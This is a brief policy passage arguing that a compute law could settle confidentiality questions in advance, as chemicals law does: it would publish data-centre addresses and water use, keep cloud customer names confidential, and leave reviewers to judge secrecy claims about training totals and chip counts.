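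Congress partly avoided that problem in chemicals law by deciding some questions in advance. Companies generally can't keep health and safety studies secret, but they don't have to justify withholding the names of their customers and suppliers. A compute law could likewise make each site's address and annual water use public, keep the names of cloud customers confidential, and leave reviewers to judge secrecy claims about training totals and chip counts.
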